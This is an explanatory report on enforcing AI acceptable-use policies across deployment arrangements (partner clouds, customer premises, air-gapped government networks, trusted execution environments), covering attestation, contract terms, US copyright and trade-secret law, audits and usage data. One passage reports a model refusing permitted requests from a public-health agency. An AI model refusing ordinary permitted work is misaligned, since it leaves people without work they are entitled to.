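# Enforcing acceptable-use policies on frontier AI models that customers and partners run themselves

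## What a developer can see and control when someone else runs the model

Companies that train large AI models set rules for their use. A business that builds on Anthropic's Claude, for instance, agrees not to use it to design weapons or track people without their consent. When the developer (the company that trained and owns the model) also runs it, its staff can monitor traffic for violations and close accounts. But developers also let cloud providers run their models, and let companies run them in their own data centres and governments on closed networks. The rules still formally apply there, but what the developer can see, stop or switch off depends on who operates the machines.

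By May 2025, Microsoft had reviewed the Israeli military's use of its products, interviewed dozens of employees and found no breach of its terms (Microsoft, 2025). It had also conceded that it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers. On August 6, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and that the calls came from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank, which Microsoft's terms prohibit.

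After the article, Microsoft hired a law firm for a second review. In September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the evidence supported parts of the reporting, namely that Israel's Ministry of Defense had been using Azure storage in the Netherlands, along with AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. Nobody had opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers that it won't do so in this type of investigation. The reviewers worked from Microsoft's financial statements, documents and emails, and Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access.

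Microsoft owned those servers, and only its own promise prevented it from looking at their contents. A developer whose model runs on another company's machines has less access to begin with. Microsoft tells customers of Foundry, its service for hosting AI models, that OpenAI and the other suppliers get no access to prompts or outputs, so if the AI services had included an outside developer's model, that developer would not have seen the prompts either. If the ministry had run everything in its own building, Microsoft would have had no storage records from the Netherlands to examine.

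### Rules for people and rules for models

An acceptable-use policy, or usage policy, is the developer's set of rules on what customers may do with a model. Developers make the rules binding by writing them into terms of service or licences, as Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* found across 30 developers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers both its direct customers and people who reach Claude through a cloud provider. Its surveillance section bars users from tracking a person's movements, communications or associations without consent, whether live or from data collected earlier. Anthropic may warn violators, or slow or end their access.

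Klyman distinguishes acceptable-use policies from "model behavior policies", which set what the model will do. A developer implements a behaviour policy by training the model to refuse certain requests, or by adding a safety classifier, a separate model that scores prompts or outputs for prohibited content and may block them. The two kinds of policy only partly overlap. For example, many developers train their models to be polite but don't forbid customers to produce rude text.

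A model decides whether to refuse based on the text of a request, while a usage policy is mostly about who is asking and why. This difference is large for surveillance. Suppose an analyst asks a model to transcribe a phone call, translate it and list the people mentioned. A call centre might ask for the same thing. Whether the policy prohibits the job depends on where the recording came from and what the analyst will do with the list, and the prompt may reveal neither. Models also sometimes refuse permitted work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fit the model to the agency's mission.

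### Five arrangements

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who can copy them can run the model, so it matters whose machine they are stored on and whether that machine's operator can read them.

**The developer's own service** can run outside the developer's own facilities. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon Web Services (AWS) in two ways. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a product in which AWS handles login and billing while Anthropic operates the model and processes the prompts. With the other product, Amazon Bedrock, AWS operates the model. Anthropic can therefore see a customer who uses the first product but not one who uses the same model through Bedrock.

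**A partner cloud**, such as Bedrock, places a host that operates the servers between the developer and the customer. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS keeps the models in deployment accounts that their developers cannot enter. AWS's *Data retention* says that for three Claude models (Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2), AWS stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, may have its own staff review them, and passes none of it to Anthropic. Anthropic keeps some influence by making human review a condition of access to those three models, and AWS rejects requests to them from customers who have not agreed to it, unless they have an approved exemption. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS also runs automated checks for breaches of its own rules and the developer's, and may suspend a customer over them. These boundaries change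 quickly. Earlier in 2026, AWS required customers of certain models to let it share their data with the developer; it now labels that setting "legacy" and shares nothing.

On **a customer's connected premises**, the model runs on a machine in the customer's building that stays linked to the developer. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* says Google offers its Gemini models this way, on hardware that Google manages and connects to the customer's local network. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the product includes safety tools that let the customer detect harmful content and enforce policy. The customer therefore runs the checks on its own conduct. Google can supply new versions and could presumably withdraw the service, but any remote control works only while the machine stays connected.

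**An air-gapped government network** has no such link because it is physically or logically cut off from outside networks. Anthropic has supplied Claude to classified US networks. An order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how little control Anthropic keeps over Claude Gov, its version for national security users, on the Department of War's systems. Once Anthropic hands the model to the department or a defence contractor, it cannot read prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitor gives prompts risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic also cannot patch the model remotely, so it has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The court called the usage policy there "a purely contractual limit".

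**Confidential serving** means running a model inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are hardware-protected areas designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering their memory. It is meant to hide the weights, the prompts or both from the other parties. It can be combined with any of the other four arrangements. For example, Google Cloud already runs its connected on-premises Gemini inside confidential virtual machines. The last row of the table covers the version that hides both weights and prompts.

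| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can read prompts | Who runs safety classifiers | Who can update the model | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Customer and developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Partner cloud (Bedrock, Foundry) | Host, on the developer's behalf | Customer and host, within the host's retention rules | Host | Developer supplies new versions; host releases them | Host; developer only through its contract with the host |
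| Customer's connected premises (Gemini) | Customer's building houses them, on a machine the developer manages | Customer | Customer, with the developer's tools | Developer, while the link is up | Customer; probably the developer, while the link is up |
| Air-gapped government network (Claude Gov) | Government or its contractor | Government | Government; the monitor records but cannot block | Government installs a replacement from the developer | Government or its contractor |
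| Confidential serving | Host stores an encrypted copy; only the TEE can decrypt it | Customer and the program inside the TEE | Only a program inside the TEE could | Whoever approves new programs and releases keys | Host, by stopping the machine; key holder, by refusing the next key |

### How a TEE decides whom to trust

A processor needs the weights and the prompt in readable form to produce an answer. Techniques for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are not yet practical at the scale of AI models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the developer Anthropic. The alternative is a trusted execution environment (TEE), which makes the data readable only inside an area of memory that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and debugging tools.

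That still leaves the question of what program is running inside. The answer comes from attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the software in the TEE. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the weights reach the program as follows:

1. Engineers build a small program whose only job is to load a model and run it. They compute a measurement of it, a kind of fingerprint that changes if anyone changes the code.
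2. The host loads the program into a TEE. The hardware measures what is actually there and signs the result. The signed statement also contains a fresh public key belonging to the program.
3. The program sends this attestation to a key service, which holds the key to the encrypted weights.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one on its approved list. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key so that only this program can open it, and sends it over. Otherwise the weights stay encrypted.
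5. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE and starts to answer prompts.

The same protection can cover prompts. The customer's software checks the attestation and encrypts each prompt so that only the program in the TEE can read it. In a simpler variant, the host decrypts the prompts on arrival and passes them on, so the host can read them but the developer can't.

All of this depends on what the approved program does. If the developer alone builds it, the customer cannot rule out a hidden function that copies prompts. If the host alone builds it, the developer cannot rule out one that copies the model's weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to inspect the source code. They also suggest that each party build the program separately and compare the results, to confirm that the running version matches the code they read.

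A developer can hide its weights from a customer who physically holds the machine running the model. This helps enforcement, because a customer who cannot copy the weights cannot retrain them to stop refusing or move them to an unsupervised server. Hiding prompts from the developer is a separate choice, and it weakens enforcement by removing evidence the developer would otherwise use. Many customers will want their prompts hidden, and a system can provide both protections at once. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* estimates a roughly 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services of this kind by mid-2027. The developer would then see no more of the prompts on its own service than it does on a government's closed network.

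Attestation alone does not fill that gap, because it can show which program is handling the phone calls but not whose calls they are or how the customer got them.

The key service is also a weaker off switch than it looks. A developer that controls it can refuse the key the next time a machine loads the weights, but a machine that has already loaded them doesn't need to request the key again unless its program requires it. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic even suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. For the models that most need protection from theft, they would put the key service inside the TEE, where the developer can withhold a key only if the program's code allows it.

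### Preventing, detecting, proving and responding

"Enforcement" covers four different tasks, and a tool that does one of them well may be useless for another.

Prevention means the prohibited use does not happen, because the model refuses, a classifier blocks the output, or the customer decides not to risk losing the contract. In the Azure case, prevention depended on the terms of service, and the second review's evidence indicates that they did not work.

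Detection means someone with an interest in the rules learns of a probable violation. Microsoft's first review missed one that a newspaper found using sources outside the company. Detection can work on limited evidence, such as an unusual jump in volume or a tip from an employee, because it only has to start an inquiry.

To prove a violation, the developer or host has to show that a particular customer broke a particular rule, with evidence strong enough to withstand the customer's denial and perhaps a lawsuit. Records of storage and AI use are consistent with a surveillance archive but also with many lawful projects, and Microsoft claimed only that they supported "elements" of the reporting. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company gave ministry representatives a chance to show that their use complied with the terms. A host that has ruled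 out reading a customer's content depends on that customer to explain much of the recorded activity.

The response to a violation can be a warning, a suspension, a claim for damages or a refusal to supply the next model. It works only if the customer loses something as a result. Microsoft could disable subscriptions because it ran the servers, but its summary cites press reports that Israel's defense ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. The company would not say how it would keep the military from shifting the work to its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, according to an Associated Press report in SecurityWeek. When Microsoft announced the cut-off, an Israeli security official told the AP that it would not damage the military's operational capabilities.

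## Use restrictions in contracts and their legal force

A developer that cannot read prompts or switch off a model still has a contract with the customer. Depending on its terms, the developer may be able to end the customer's access itself, or ask a court or arbitrator for money or an order to stop. So far, developers have mostly cut customers off. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) found that no company had yet sought money or a court order to enforce its terms for an AI model. They doubt that such terms would hold up in court.

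### Anthropic's terms for Claude on Google's cloud

In March 2024, Anthropic (2024) published terms for businesses that used Claude through Vertex AI, Google's service for hosting models. Google ran the model and collected the fees, but each customer also made a contract directly with Anthropic, which it accepted by clicking or by starting to use Claude. Suppose one of these customers used Claude to analyse phone calls recorded without consent.

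The terms incorporated Anthropic's usage policy by reference, so the policy was part of the contract even though Anthropic published it on a separate web page. Breaking the policy's surveillance rule was therefore a breach of contract. Anthropic could also change the policy on its own. TechTarget's *Business vs. provider* points out that this arrangement benefits AI companies, since changing a contract normally takes both sides' agreement.

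Many customers build Claude into products for end users who have no contract with Anthropic. The usual solution is a flow-down clause, in which the customer agrees to pass the rules on to those users. Anthropic asked for "reasonable efforts" to ensure that end users complied. A software company that copied the policy into its own terms and acted on complaints would probably have met that standard, even if a detective agency used its product to process intercepted calls. Anthropic could not then have accused the software company of breaking its promise, but it could still have had the company cut off, because the suspension clause applied when the customer "or any User" violated the policy.

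Customers also had to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including about who they were and how they used Claude. Anthropic had few other ways to find out, since it could not read prompts on Vertex and received only usage data. The clause set no deadline and gave Anthropic no right to inspect. It is perhaps useful mainly because refusing to answer is also a breach, and is far easier to prove than surveillance.

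Anthropic could "require that Google suspend" a customer if it reasonably believed that the customer or an end user was violating the policy. It did not have to prove the violation or give advance warning, and it owed nothing for the customer's losses, apparently even if the suspicion was wrong. But Google was not a party to these terms, so any duty to carry out the suspension had to come from a separate agreement between Anthropic and Google.

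Ending the contract altogether was slower, but Anthropic could do so on 30 days' notice without giving a reason or evidence. If it instead alleged a serious breach, the customer had 30 days to fix it.

Under an indemnity clause, the customer had to take over the defence and pay any judgment if an outsider sued Anthropic over the customer's prompts or over a prohibited use. The clause covered only such claims, so the customer owed Anthropic nothing under it if the people on the recordings never learned of the recordings or sued only the customer.

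Disputes between Anthropic and the customer went first to informal talks and then to a single arbitrator in San Francisco, although either side could still ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. The terms also barred each side from making public statements about the customer's use of Claude without the other's permission, so if Anthropic had discovered the surveillance, it would have needed the customer's consent to tell a newspaper.

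### What has changed since 2024

Claude on Google's cloud now falls under Anthropic's general terms for businesses, the *Commercial Terms of Service*, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the current version of those terms to June 17, 2025, and the usage policy they incorporate to November 12, 2026. A customer that signed up in 2025 therefore has to follow rules that Anthropic wrote later. The duty to answer questions, the indemnity and the rules on termination are much the same as in 2024.

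The most important change is that Anthropic may now keep and review prompts and outputs from some models. In 2024 it told customers that it had no access to their prompts or outputs on Vertex, and it repeated this in its *Service Specific Terms* (2025), a supplement to the general terms. The current version makes an exception for "Covered Models", which Anthropic judges to have capabilities that create a higher risk if misused. Anthropic (2026) introduced the retention rule on June 9, 2026, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models so far, including the widely available Claude Fable 5.2.

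Customers who use Claude Fable 5 on Google's cloud must agree to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic unless they have an approved exemption. Anthropic still doesn't see prompts or outputs from most other Claude models there. Anthropic says the sharing requirement applies on every cloud platform that offers the models it covers.

Anthropic has also dropped the phrase "reasonable efforts". The current wording is that the customer "and its Users may only use the Services in compliance with these Terms". Because a contract cannot bind people who never agreed to it, the likely effect is that the customer is now in breach whenever an end user violates the policy, however careful the customer was. Under this wording, the software company with the detective agency among its users could not have defended itself by showing that it had made reasonable efforts.

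Among the smaller changes, Anthropic now "may suspend" access, with no mention of Google, but for models on Google's servers this is probably only a difference in wording. The ban on public statements is gone, although prompts and outputs remain the customer's confidential information. Customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK now contract with Anthropic's Irish company under Irish law, so the American cases discussed below would not decide their disputes.

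### Models on the customer's own servers

All of this assumes that a host runs the model and can cut the customer off. Developers that let customers install models on their own servers write somewhat different contracts.

The *Client License Agreement* of the Canadian developer Cohere, last updated in July 2026, covers models that a customer buys through a reseller and runs on its own premises or in its private cloud. The customer must follow Cohere's usage policy, must not permit anyone else to break it, and must avoid uses that harm Cohere's reputation. A newspaper report about surveillance might damage that reputation even if nobody could prove exactly what the model had contributed.

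Cohere's indemnity is broader than Anthropic's. Cohere's customers must cover claims over any use that "results in death, injury, or damage", even if they followed every rule. Cohere can also require usage reports and carry out audits, which Anthropic's terms do not provide for.

Cohere is less able to stop a customer once its model is on the customer's machines. Its *Usage Policy* lets it restrict, suspend or terminate access after a violation. But according to its *Private Deployment* guide, customers use a licence key to download and run the packages that contain the model. Cohere can presumably refuse new downloads, while a package already on the customer's machines may keep running unless the software checks the key again.

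The French developer Mistral AI puts more effort into protecting the weights than into restricting their use. Its *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) require customers with access to the weights to keep them secret and report any leak immediately. Mistral AI watermarks each copy to make it traceable, but the watermark does not give the company access to the copy or the customer's data. When the contract ends, the customer has seven days to destroy all its copies and certify that it has done so.

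These terms also forbid customers to violate "any of our policies". However, Mistral AI's usage policy, as ConductAtlas quotes it, "does not apply to Mistral AI Products deployed on a customer's infrastructure" or a partner's. For products that can generate audio, though, the terms require customers to follow the usage policy and ban them from cloning voices without consent. A customer that transcribes intercepted calls on its own servers would mainly be limited by the law and the rights of the people on the recordings, which the terms protect separately. If a government had lawfully authorised the interception, Mistral AI might have no rule to cite. It does reserve the right to end access when continued use could harm "anyone else", which may be broad enough to cover this case.

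Mistral AI (2026) has separate terms for models on customers' own infrastructure. If an audit finds unauthorised use, Mistral AI can charge the fees the customer should have paid or order the customer to destroy unauthorised copies, and it keeps any other remedies it has. These terms work well against a company that pays for 50 seats and uses 80, but they do little about a company that uses the seats it has paid for to conduct surveillance.

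### Promises and conditions

In US law, what a developer can claim when a use restriction is broken depends partly on whether the restriction is a promise or a condition. If a licence lets a company copy a program, and the company agrees in return not to use it for surveillance, that agreement is a promise. If the company breaks it, the developer can claim contract damages, a sum meant to put the developer where it would have been if the company had kept the promise.

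If the licence instead allows copying only on condition that the company does not use the program for surveillance, a company that breaks the condition may have no permission to copy, and copying without permission infringes copyright. The developer can then claim the infringer's profits. If it registered the copyright in time, it can choose to claim up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement without proving any loss. It can also sue people who never signed the contract.

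The best-known case on conditions is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), which concerned free software for programming the chips in model locomotives. Robert Jacobsen managed the group of volunteers who wrote it. Anyone could copy and change the software, provided that they credited the authors and described their changes. Matthew Katzer's company copied files from it into a commercial product and did neither. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that these requirements were conditions, partly because the license used the words "provided that", so breaking them could infringe copyright.

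The appeal judges recognised that someone who gives software away will struggle to prove a financial loss, and they worried that licences for such software might be meaningless without injunctions. But when the case returned to the trial court, the judge refused Jacobsen a preliminary injunction for lack of evidence of actual or likely harm.

Two years later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, set a limit. Blizzard's terms of use for its online game World of Warcraft banned bots. A company called MDY sold a bot that played the game's early levels for the buyer. Running a program copies it into the computer's memory, so Blizzard argued that players who used the bot were copying the game without permission.

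In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the breach involves something that copyright controls, such as copying or distributing the work. It found that using a bot does not involve any such act. The judges reasoned that otherwise a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into infringement by adding a licence condition against it.

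A ban on surveillance is much more like Blizzard's ban on bots than Jacobsen's demand for credit. A court that followed *MDY* would probably treat Cohere's ban as a promise rather than a condition, even though Cohere grants its licence "subject to" the customer's compliance. Transcribing an intercepted call involves no more copying of Cohere's software than transcribing a sales call does. Cohere would have a much better copyright claim if the customer installed the model on unlicensed machines or passed it to another company. The distinction between promises and conditions hardly matters for a customer that uses Claude through Google's cloud, because that customer doesn't copy the model at all.

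### Weak copyright and the trade-secret reply

Even a well-drafted license condition has no force under copyright law if the developer has no copyright to license, and Henderson and Lemley think developers often have none. In their view, model weights may be purely functional, essentially a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and US copyright law does not protect procedures. AI companies generally don't claim to own the outputs either, and under current law they probably couldn't.

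Anthropic transfers its rights in outputs to customers "subject to" their compliance with its terms, which suggests that violators would forfeit them, but it transfers only the rights it has, "if any". Copyright does protect the software that loads and runs a model, because it is ordinary code. Henderson and Lemley note that most AI companies don't distribute this software. Companies that do, like Cohere, therefore have a bit more copyrighted material to license.

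Two other federal laws offer limited help. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits selling tools that get around technical protections on copyrighted works. Blizzard won part of its case against MDY under this law, because MDY's bot evaded software that Blizzard used to detect cheating. If weights have no copyright, the law may not protect them. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, punishes unauthorised access, but a paying customer has authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not break that law when he took money to look up a licence plate in a database that he had permission to use, even though his purpose was improper.

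Developers can still sue for breach of contract, but Henderson and Lemley argue that even these claims are uncertain because of preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are much the same as copyright claims. In 2022, a federal appeals court held that copyright law preempted a contract claim by the lyrics website Genius, which accused Google of copying lyrics from its pages. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics.

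A ban on training a rival model with Claude's outputs is open to a similar objection. A ban on surveillance is less vulnerable, because it governs what the customer does to other people and has little to do with copying. Henderson and Lemley also expect bans on competition to fare worse than rules on responsible use.

Their argument is strongest for models that anyone can download, because a user may have received the weights from a stranger and never agreed to any terms. It is weaker for a bank that signs a contract for access to Claude, because Anthropic does not need copyright in the weights to sell a service on agreed terms. Anthropic can also stop serving a customer without a judge's approval.

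Henderson and Lemley are not troubled that many of these terms may be unenforceable, because they think the terms discourage legitimate research and restrict competition. They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI to prohibit. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses stronger measures, including voiding problematic terms and penalising companies for accumulating unenforceable ones.

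Closed weights may be protected as trade secrets. US law protects information that is valuable because others don't have it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and it doesn't require the information to have an author. Weights that a developer shares only under strict confidentiality terms probably qualify, which may be one reason Mistral AI's terms describe them as "highly confidential". A court can order someone to stop using a misappropriated secret and award the owner its losses or the other side's gains. If the misappropriation was wilful, the court can award up to twice that amount in addition.

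A customer can use a model to spy on thousands of people without disclosing its weights. The federal trade secret statute also covers some uses of a secret by someone who had a duty to limit its use, but it is unclear whether a court would apply this to a customer that has a valid licence and runs the model for a prohibited purpose. The developer's claim is much simpler once the licence has ended, because the customer then has no permission to use the weights for anything. A trade secret claim does not help against customers on Google's cloud, because they never receive the weights.

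### Damages when the victim is someone else

A developer that proves a breach of contract still has to show what the breach cost it. If a customer uses Claude to track people, those people suffer most of the harm. Anthropic has received its fees, which may be higher than usual because processing thousands of calls takes a lot of computing. Its reputation may suffer and other customers may leave, but such losses are hard to measure. Anthropic's terms also exclude most of them, since neither side can claim lost profits, revenue or goodwill from the other.

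Both the 2024 Vertex terms and the current general terms cap each side's remaining liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A customer that had spent $40,000 on Claude in that period would owe Anthropic at most $40,000, however many people it had tracked. The cap applies "regardless of the form of action", so it might limit damages even if Anthropic won a copyright claim. The indemnity is exempt, so the customer could owe Anthropic more than the cap only if someone else sued Anthropic first.

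Mistral AI's terms do not cap what a customer owes for breaching the use restrictions, but Mistral AI would still have to prove a loss. Agreeing in advance on the sum owed for a breach might work better. California law generally allows this between businesses unless the clause was unreasonable when they signed. Anthropic's Vertex terms contained no such clause.

The people under surveillance would have trouble enforcing the contract. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), California's supreme court held that an outsider can sue on a contract only if, among other requirements, benefiting the outsider was a motivating purpose of the parties. They could cite the usage policy, which Anthropic describes as intended to prevent "real-world harm", but it would be harder to argue that the customer meant to benefit them. They would probably do better to sue the customer under privacy law, if they found out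 about the surveillance.

### Ranking the remedies

The table ranks six remedies by how likely they are to stop a prohibited use, with 1 being the most likely. The ranking is a judgement, and the evidence required is based on Anthropic's current terms and general US law.

| Remedy | What the developer needs | Rank if a host runs the model | Rank if the customer holds a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
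| Suspension | Reasonable belief that there is a violation | 1 | 6 |
| Termination | 30 days' notice | 2 | 3 |
| Refusal to supply later models | Nothing | 3 | 1 |
| Warning | A suspicion | 4 | 4 |
| Injunction | Evidence of a breach and of harm that money cannot repair | 5 | 2 |
| Damages | Evidence of a breach and of a financial loss | 6 | 5 |

When a host runs the model, suspension is the best remedy because it takes effect as soon as the host acts, and the customer has to argue its case without access. Termination ends access permanently but takes a month. A warning is useful when the customer doesn't know what one of its users is doing, but much less useful when the surveillance is the customer's own project. The developer rarely needs an injunction, except perhaps against a customer that keeps coming back under new names.

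Once the customer has a working copy of the model, the contract still provides all six remedies. But suspending or terminating the licence does not stop the model from running on the customer's machines, so a suspension is little more than a warning.

Refusing to supply later models still works because the developer needs neither a court nor evidence. How much this affects the customer depends on what they use the model for. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, version 5.1 in August and version 5.2 in November, so a customer given a copy in June and then refused later versions would have been two versions behind within about five months. That would matter to a software company, but an agency that transcribes and translates phone calls might be happy with the old model for years, or it could switch to a competitor's.

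An injunction is the only remedy on the list that can legally force the customer to stop, since a court can punish a company that disobeys. The main difficulty in getting one is evidence, because the developer has to show that the customer is breaking the rules, and the prompts that would prove it are on the customer's servers. When the customer is a government, the law also limits who can sue it and for what.

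Use restrictions are easier to enforce if the developer terminates the licence first. All use is then unauthorised, so the developer only has to prove that the customer is still running the model, not what the customer is using it for. Continued use also gives the developer its most straightforward trade-secret claim and a plausible copyright claim over the software that runs the model. If the customer has certified under Mistral AI's terms that it destroyed its copies, it has also made a false statement in writing. The developer would still need a way to detect a copy running on a server it cannot see.

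## Usage reports and audits

Anthropic can have a customer suspended once it reasonably believes that the customer is breaking the rules. When another company runs the model, Anthropic usually has to base that belief on records that leave out the prompts, or on a report from someone who has read them.

### What usage data can suggest

In its 2024 terms for Claude on Google's cloud, Anthropic said it received usage data "to monitor compliance" with its usage policy and to understand how the service performed. The data excluded prompts and outputs, and the only example in the terms was the volume of a customer's use. Anthropic's terms for Amazon Bedrock had the same clause and named AWS, the host, as the source of the data.

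If a company that normally sends 2,000 requests a day starts sending 200,000 every night, it may have begun to analyse transcripts of intercepted phone calls, or it may be summarising ten years of customer complaints. The other records that a host could pass on are just as ambiguous.

| Record | What it might suggest | A lawful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Bulk analysis of intercepted calls | A backlog of customer-service calls |
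| Timing | A program that processes recordings as they arrive, day and night | Offices in several time zones |
| Account identity | The customer sells tracking software to police forces | The company is using Claude to write its manuals |
| Region | Use from a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude | An employee on a business trip |
| Enabled tools | Web search and code execution, to look people up and merge records about them | Market research |

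Usage data work best for enforcing rules about things the data record. Anthropic's terms allow use only in supported countries, so thousands of requests from anywhere else would be strong evidence of a breach. The surveillance rule depends on whether the people on the recordings consented, which usage data don't show.

Combining records helps less than one might expect, because lawful customers vastly outnumber unlawful ones. For example, suppose 10 of a host's 10,000 customers run surveillance projects, and all 10 show heavy use at night. If 5% of the remaining customers do too, about 500 lawful businesses fit the same pattern. If a developer suspended every customer who fit it, about 98% of those suspended would be lawful businesses.

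Account identity is also limited because it identifies only the customer. If a detective agency uses a software company's product to process intercepted calls, the host's records show the software company, not the agency.

Usage data are more informative when the developer knows what the customer said it would do. According to AWS, Anthropic requires first-time Bedrock customers to describe their use case, and AWS grants access as soon as they submit the form, so nobody has time to check the answer before access begins. One form can cover a whole organisation, and customers who connect through one particular AWS endpoint don't have to fill it in. Google's procedure was stricter when Claude 3 was current, at least on paper. An answer in the forum thread *Privacy, Vertex and Claude 3* describes a request form that Google passed to Anthropic for approval.

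If a company declares that it will write marketing copy and then sends 200,000 requests a night, Anthropic has a contractual right to ask why. Anthropic's terms for schools and for US government agencies that buy through a reseller give it the same right. These requests are limited because the customer chooses what to disclose, whereas an audit lets someone else make that choice.

### How software companies audit licences

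Software companies have audited business customers for decades, mostly to find out whether they use more copies than they paid for. The contracts differ, but they generally settle the same six matters:

- **Trigger.** Many vendors may audit once a year without giving a reason. Others need grounds to suspect underpayment.
- **Notice.** The vendor writes to the customer in advance, often 30 or 45 days.
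- **Auditor.** The vendor sends its own staff or an accounting firm that has signed a confidentiality agreement.
- **Scope.** The auditor may look at installation records, user lists and purchase records, and often runs a program that counts copies.
- **Cost.** The vendor usually pays, unless the shortfall exceeds a threshold such as 5%.
- **Penalty.** The customer buys the missing licences, sometimes at more than the normal price.

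If a customer has paid for 500 licences at $1,000 each and the auditor counts 560 copies, the customer owes $60,000 for the other 60. It also pays for the audit because the shortfall is above 5%. The two sides may argue about whether a test machine needs a licence, but they can usually agree on how many machines there are.

Very little of this applies to an audit of what a customer uses a model for. An auditor who wants to know whether a project that analyses phone calls is lawful has to find out where the recordings came from, whether anyone consented, whether a court authorised the interception and what the analysts did with the results. The answers are in warrants, contracts with phone companies and employees' memories, so even an auditor with every prompt might not find them.

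The usual notice period also gives customers time to hide misuse. A company can't easily take software away from 60 designers who need it, but it can pause a surveillance project for 45 days. And if a customer kept its own logs for only 30 days, the minimum for which Anthropic retains prompts from its most capable models, everything logged before a 45-day notice would be gone when the auditor arrived.

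Vendors do so many software licence audits partly because the audits can pay for themselves in extra fees. An audit of what a customer uses a model for brings in no extra fees, and if it finds a violation, the developer may have to drop a paying customer. A developer that suspects a large customer therefore has a financial reason not to investigate. The developer also can't charge more as a penalty, as a vendor would after a licence audit, because that would amount to selling permission for a prohibited use.

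A workable clause would probably need different terms for all six matters. The trigger could be a credible press report, a complaint from someone affected, or a change in volume that the customer cannot explain. The customer could get a few days' notice but would have to stop deleting logs immediately. An outside auditor would examine one named project rather than the whole company. The developer would pay for the audit unless the auditor found a breach, in which case the customer would have to stop the project, destroy the project's output and pay a sum fixed in advance. Many customers, particularly governments and banks, would refuse to sign this.

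Cohere and Mistral AI reserve a right to audit, but it is unclear whether any developer has used such a right against an AI customer. Audits are normally confidential and many contracts send disputes to private arbitration, so the public might not hear of one. Microsoft's two reviews of the Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud are the nearest well-documented example, but Microsoft examined its own records rather than the ministry's.

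### Certification and outside auditors

The cheapest alternative is certification, in which the customer declares in writing, perhaps once a year, that it has followed the rules. A dishonest customer will sign anyway, but the declaration helps prevent carelessness, because an executive who has to sign it will usually ask someone how the company uses the model. It also lets the developer make a simpler accusation later, that the customer made a false statement.

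The usefulness of a customer's compliance statement depends on its wording. "We comply with the usage policy" commits the customer to little more than the contract already does, and lets it claim later that it read the policy differently. It would be better to have the customer list every project that processes recordings of people, with the source of the recordings, the legal basis and the name of the manager responsible. If a project using intercepted calls later comes to light, the customer will have either left it off the list or described it falsely. A developer can check some of these statements against usage data, for example by asking why the listed projects account for only a third of the volume.

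A second option is an independent auditor who reads the customer's records but must keep them confidential. The auditor could tell the developer only whether the customer broke a particular rule. This partly answers the most common objection to audits, that a bank or hospital cannot let an AI company read its clients' files. The answer is only partial because those clients have not agreed to let an auditor read their files either.

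With an outside audit, the developer has to trust a conclusion that it cannot check. If the customer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor may hope for more work from the same customer. If the developer chooses and pays, the customer may worry that the auditor will pass on trade secrets. The developer and customer could agree on a list of acceptable firms in the contract and let the developer pick one when a dispute arises. For a military network, the auditor would also need a security clearance, which the government itself grants.

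### Logs in the customer's hands

A third option is for the customer to keep full logs and open them only on grounds defined in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently built similar services for customers who object to the developer storing their prompts.

Anthropic admitted in a risk report that its 30-day retention rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a substitute that the company then worked on with more than 100 customers. The customer stores its prompts and outputs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop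 cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen passwords. They send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate.

The public beta opened in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that a warning contains no prompts or outputs, and that no employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can review the conversations behind it.

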